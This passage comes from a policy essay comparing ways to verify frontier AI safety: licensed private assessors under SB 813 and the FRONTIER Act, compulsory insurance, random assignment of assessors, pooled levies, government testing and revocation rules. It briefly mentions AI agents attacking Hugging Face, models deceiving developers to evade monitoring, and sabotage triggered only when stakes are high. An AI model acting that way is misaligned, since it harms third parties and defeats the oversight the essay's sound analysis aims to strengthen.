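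The policy analyst Dean Ball calls a related plan "private governance" and likens it to bank supervision. In his 2025 version, developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. That protection would create a regulatory licence. Hadfield and Clark's plan is very different because it makes oversight compulsory and doesn't depend on such a reward.

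Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's idea into model legislation built around IVOs. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) names Fathom as the source of SB 813. The model has also reached Virginia, where a state commission is to study it, and Connecticut, where a certificate from the pilot programme would help a company in court but not shield it completely.

These plans rightly assume that governments have too few AI specialists and that a fixed technical rule would soon be out of date. They also assume that the state can set an outcome and check whether licensees achieve it, which is true only for some risks. If the cars overseen by one private regulator have 100 serious crashes and those overseen by another have 200 over the same distance, an official can see which regulator is doing worse. But suppose one assessor's clients have a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year,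 and another's have twice that. After ten years, the first assessor has a 99% chance of a clean record and the second has a 98% chance. Their records would probably be identical, so an official would have to judge their methods, which takes the expertise that governments lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need to build that expertise.

### The problem of choosing and paying

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, also wants private oversight but thinks the IVO model has the wrong incentives. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that assessors hoping for repeat business will grade gently and developers will choose those that do, so competition makes assessments more lenient. Supporters answer that the government can revoke a lenient assessor's licence. Weil replies that this requires a public body able to second-guess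 technical judgements and resist powerful companies. If the government could reliably create such a body, it would have much less reason to use private assessors.

A government can check a sample of outside assessments with fewer people than it would need to do them all itself. Tax authorities audit a small share of returns, and the possibility of an audit leads many other taxpayers to report honestly. A government with twenty specialists could not assess every frontier model thoroughly, but it might repeat a few assessments a year. This works best when the second assessment can show who was right, such as when a tester gets past a safeguard that the first assessor had approved. Cotra finds no settled methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of an AI system, so on that risk the government would often be comparing one opinion with another.

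Weil's point about selection is harder to answer. The FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, requires an IVO to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, but has each developer hire its own. It bans compliance auditors from charging fees that depend on the result. The ban does not cover IVOs, so the Under Secretary would have to add one by regulation. The bill also does not stop a developer from replacing an IVO after a critical report. American companies listed on a stock exchange must tell investors within four business days when they change auditors, and must report recent disagreements. A similar rule for AI developers would cost almost nothing and make it much harder to hide a change of assessor after bad news.

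#### Dependence without a fee

An assessor can refuse payment and still depend on the developer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes such a case with unusual candour. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how the company's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July.

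METR took no fee, but it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request, and left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for fixing the problem. OpenAI could redact anything not public. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

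METR writes in a footnote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it knew a report like this might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These considerations affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. A conflict-of-interest rule about fees would not have caught this influence.

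In *California is deciding who may verify AI*, Stan (2026) connects the free credits with the new California law and notes that METR spent them on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR needed the model's help because the agents' records were far too long for three people to read, but METR acknowledged that the model might have misled it.

Good relations between OpenAI and the team also helped the inquiry. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited the team back twice after the team pointed out gaps in the data. The number of available agent records grew from about 285 to about 1,300.

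METR relies on donations, some of them made through pooled philanthropic funds, along with support from Britain's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers. Donors could in principle have paid for the $400,000 of computing in place of the free credits, but only OpenAI could have supplied its internal records. A legal right of access would therefore do more for METR's independence than a ban on free credits. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed IVOs a right of access to unredacted records, staff and systems, but METR would have to become an IVO to use it.

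### Compulsory insurance

Weil would give the assessor's job to an insurer. Each frontier developer would have to carry liability insurance, with a legal minimum level of cover that depended on its activities, and would get no immunity in return. The insurer could hire an organisation such as METR to examine the developer. The insurer could also charge more if the risk was high or hard to judge, and refuse to continue the cover until the developer fixed a problem. Unlike an assessor, which keeps its fee even if it clears a dangerous model, the insurer would have to pay the claims.

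Weil sees the history of Underwriters Laboratories as support for this. The organization grew out of a bureau founded in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and Weil thinks this still works because the people an appliance might hurt are usually the ones who bought it. Frontier AI mostly endangers people other than its buyers, so car insurance is a better model. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

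Weil argues, against sceptics, that insurers can price AI risks without a record of losses, as they did for satellite launches and nuclear reactors by charging more where the evidence was thin. The same pricing for AI would give developers a reason to make their systems easier to examine. Policies would last a year and cover a developer's whole operation, with a fresh review if the developer started a new frontier training run or released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

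The plan addresses the complaint about leniency better than licensing does, but not completely. Developers would also choose and pay their insurers, and they would favour the lowest premium, which tends to come from the insurer with the most optimistic estimate of the risk. That insurer eventually loses money for being too optimistic, but perhaps only after several years with few claims. AIG had its own money at stake when it sold protection on mortgage securities, and it still needed a government rescue. Weil agrees that bearing the risk is necessary but not sufficient for good verification, and wants insurers to hold enough capital for the losses they cover.

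The government would probably also need AI expertise to run such a system, although Weil suggests otherwise. Officials would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. But whether the minimum should be $1 billion or $50 billion depends on how much damage a model could do, and an insurer's solvency depends on how many AI claims could arrive at once.

#### Catastrophes too large to insure

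Weil concedes that insurance premiums will hardly reflect the worst risks. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than any private pool of money could cover. An insurer can lose no more than its capital, so for disasters with losses above that amount, it has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

Suppose a developer has an insurance policy with a $5 billion limit. Each year the developer has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm and a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion.

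| Event | Expected harm per year | Insurer's expected payment per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| 0.1% chance of $1 trillion | $1 billion | $5 million |

A premium based on these payments would reflect about 1.5% of the expected harm. A precaution that halved the chance of the larger disaster would save the public an average of $500 million a year, but it would save the insurer only $2.5 million. If the precaution cost a developer $50 million, a lower premium would offset almost none of that.

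Weil proposes several additions for this reason. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones, while the government would monitor risks not reflected in premiums. All frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as nuclear operators do. Courts could also award punitive damages after a near miss, large enough to reflect the catastrophe that almost happened.

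Weil adds that many precautions reduce both kinds of harm, and the Hugging Face attack supports this. Its direct damage was modest, but the weakened safeguards and failed containment behind it could also contribute to something far worse. However, a test of whether a model would sabotage its developer only when the stakes were very high might prevent few ordinary claims, so an insurer would have little reason to pay for it. Weil's plan therefore still needs public money or public orders to address the frontier AI risks that worry people most.

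### Taking the choice away from the developer

Congress came close to trying this with credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Democrat Al Franken and Republican Roger Wicker. It would have stopped issuers of complex securities from choosing who gave the first rating. A new board under the SEC, with investors in the majority, would have assigned an agency to each deal. The board could have used a lottery or a rota and given more work to agencies with better records. Issuers could still have paid for additional ratings.

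The final Dodd-Frank Act instead required the SEC to study the problem and then act, with the Senate's plan as the default. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in May 2013, but it never created the board, so nobody knows how the plan would have worked for ratings.

Good evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories, published in 2013. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they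 also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a polluting plant as compliant, and their factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that random assignment would work on its own. Repeat measurements probably mattered a great deal, and they were possible because a second technician could put a probe in the same chimney. Tests of AI safeguards are similar enough for the lesson to carry over, but judgements about loss of control are less similar.

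Assigning AI assessors would create its own problems. Few organisations can do the work, and a pure lottery might send specialists in deceptive behaviour to test for biological weapons risks. A public board would have to match assessors to risks, which requires expertise and gives the board power to reward its friends. Developers would also object, with some reason, to admitting people they had not chosen to their most secret work, so the board would need strict security rules. These problems seem manageable with a handful of frontier developers, whereas rating boards would have faced thousands of securities.

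The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when it lacks information or suspects a serious risk, and appoint independent experts to do the work. The developer has no say in who examines its model. Europe appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel in June, according to Stan. But the Commission's evaluations are meant for particular cases, so developers will still invite most assessors of frontier models.

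**Pooled funding** separates an assessor's income from any single client. Developers would pay a levy, and a public body or foundation would distribute the money to assessors. The FRONTIER Act already makes large developers pay fees, though only to cover the cost of a registration system. A larger levy need not be a heavy burden. A "very large" developer under the bill spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. Accenture alone expects to invest an average of $200 million a year in testing and related work with Anthropic. Five developers at the bill's threshold could raise that sum with 1.2% of their AI spending. But if developers could still choose their assessors, the pooled money would go to the assessors they liked, so the levy would be much more useful if assessors were also assigned to developers.

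**Government testing** means the developer neither chooses nor pays the tester. Government testers can also see classified intelligence, for example on biological weapons, that a private firm might not get. However, the government has to compete with developers for staff, and political leaders may not welcome a finding that embarrasses an important industry. America's testing centre belongs to the Department of Commerce, part of whose job is to promote American business. If the centre became the only tester, everyone who relied on it would miss the same risks it did. A small public team that repeats some private assessments and investigates serious incidents would avoid most of these problems, and would give the government people who could tell a good report from a bad one.

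### Limiting the effect of a wrong assessment

Even an assessor with no reason to please anyone will make mistakes. A second assessor with different methods can catch some of them, provided that the two don't tend to miss the same things. While specialists are scarce, though, every second assessment uses people who could have been examining another model. A law could reserve second assessments for the most dangerous capabilities, plus a few chosen at random. It would also have to specify who decides when the two assessors disagree, because a developer that can rely on the more favourable report gets another chance to pass.

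Expiry dates deal with findings that were right when the assessor made them but have since gone out of date. A report on a model's safeguards could lapse after six months, or as soon as the developer gave the model important new tools. But renewal creates the repeat business Weil worries about, and a yearly check can become a formality. Many certificates lapsing on one day would also produce a cliff effect, so the dates should be staggered.

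Legislators can also set an expiry date for the law's own reliance on assessments, which at least puts the burden of acting on those who want the reliance to continue. If the SEC's 1975 rule on NRSROs had been due to expire after five years unless renewed, someone would have had to defend it in 1980. An expiry date doesn't guarantee that the reliance will end on time, since the SEC staff's six-month relief for Ford Credit lasted more than a decade. Neither SB 813 nor the FRONTIER Act has such a clause. California must review its criteria regularly, but the law lets the system continue indefinitely unless someone changes it.

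Using a result only as evidence, as the enacted SB 813 does, leaves the decision with a judge, jury or official. A flattering report then has less legal value, and a court can give little weight to a weak one. But developers can't know in advance how much an audit will help them, so fewer will volunteer for one. A legislature could solve that by requiring the audit, as Illinois's SB 315 does, while having courts treat it only as evidence, as California does. Officials who use assessments should also have to give their own reasons. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders meet this standard, because an IVO's referral alone cannot justify a final order.

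### Revoking an assessor's licence

The FRONTIER Act relies more on the threat of revocation than on any of these designs. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected. It could keep the licence only if it had warned of the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and the failure came from the developer's refusal to make them, not from the IVO's own methods.

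The rule's best feature is that it can apply before a catastrophe happens. Inadequate mitigation is enough to trigger it, and developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including some in which a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring. A serious near miss could therefore put an assessor out of business.

But under this rule, an IVO would lose its licence whether it had barely looked or had used the best available methods and missed a flaw nobody knew how to find. An IVO can protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness and recommending a correction for each. Officials would then get long reports in which the serious warnings were hard to find. Rating agencies seem to have reacted similarly to the Dodd-Frank Act, issuing lower ratings that were less informative to investors.

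The bill also requires revocation if an IVO fails to comply with its obligations. Read literally, this would require revocation even for a report filed a day late. Suspensions and fines would allow penalties proportionate to the failure, though the Under Secretary's regulations might provide some of this flexibility. The bill does provide for expert panels to advise on issuing and revoking licences.

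SB 813 takes nearly the opposite approach. The enacted text, reproduced by GovBuddy, requires the state agency to write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. These must consider misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. The failure of an AI system that the IVO had approved isn't on the list. Leaving it out is fairer to a careful assessor that was unlucky, but a lenient one that keeps good records could hold its designation for years. Under a better rule, the agency would investigate an IVO when a system it approved fails, and base any penalty on the IVO's conduct. Governor Newsom also signed the companion bill, AB 1405, which sets independence standards for auditors in a new state registry, as CIO Dive reports.

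Any threat of revocation is weaker when there are few assessors. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, a jury convicted its auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but by then only four firms were left that could audit the largest companies. In 2005 federal prosecutors let one of the four, KPMG, avoid a trial over illegal tax shelters by paying $456 million, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared losing another firm.

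The FRONTIER Act handles the initial shortage of assessors well. No developer has to hire an IVO until a year after the government first licenses one with the capacity to take on work. This avoids a standoff like the one over Ford's bonds. The bill makes no similar allowance for later shortages. If the Under Secretary revoked the licence of an IVO that served three developers, all three would need a replacement at once and could face daily penalties until they found one. A grace period, with a government team standing in for the IVO, would make it easier for the Under Secretary to revoke a licence.

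#### The yearly market report

Congress would get some warning of such a shortage. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to report every year on the market for IVOs. The report must cover the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity, barriers to new ones and threats to their independence from the AI industry, and recommend ways to protect that independence. It helps that the office is outside the Department of Commerce, where an Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary would grant the licences.

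The required contents describe the supply of assessors much better than the quality of their work. Four additional figures would make the report more useful:

- how often developers changed IVOs within a year of a critical report
- the share of each IVO's income that came from its largest client
- how often a repeat assessment contradicted the original
- how many IVOs used the same tests or subcontractors for each risk

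The first two would reveal pressure to be lenient, and the others would reveal poor or overlapping work. The government could collect all of them without judging any models. Congress might still ignore the report, but officials would find it harder to claim later that nobody could have known.

### Comparing the designs

The designs work better in combination than alone. On the evidence available in 2026, the most promising law would require assessments but treat their results only as evidence. A public board would assign the assessors, pay them from a levy and order some repeat assessments by different methods. The scheme would end after a few years unless the legislature renewed it. Developers would keep their ordinary liability and would have to insure against losses that insurers can pay.

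The strongest objection to such a law is that it would need a competent board. A government that cannot find perhaps a few dozen capable people should avoid giving assessments any fixed legal effect, because it would have no way to notice when the assessments were wrong. The table shows the effect of each design on its own.

| Design | Shopping for assessors | Assessment monoculture | Liability gap | Difficulty of reversal |
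|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed assessors chosen by developers | Remains, unless officials detect leniency | Depends on how freely assessors choose methods | No help, and worse if the law grants immunity | High once an industry depends on licences |
| Compulsory insurance | Reduced for insurable losses | Little help if insurers hire the same assessors | Reduced up to the policy limit | Fairly high, since contracts grow up around policies |
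| Assignment by a public body | Largely removed | Reduced if the body seeks variety | No effect | Moderate |
| Pooled funding alone | Slightly reduced | No direct effect | No effect | Low |
| Government testing | Removed | Worse if the state is the only tester | No help, since governments are hard to sue | Lower, because officials keep their own expertise |
| Second assessor with different methods | Reduced if the developer cannot pick the better result | Greatly reduced | Little effect | No effect |
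| Expiry dates | Possibly worse, through repeat business | No effect | No effect | Much lower if the law itself expires |
| Results as evidence only | Reduced, because a good result earns less | Slightly reduced, if courts look at other evidence | Reduced, because claims against the developer survive | Low |
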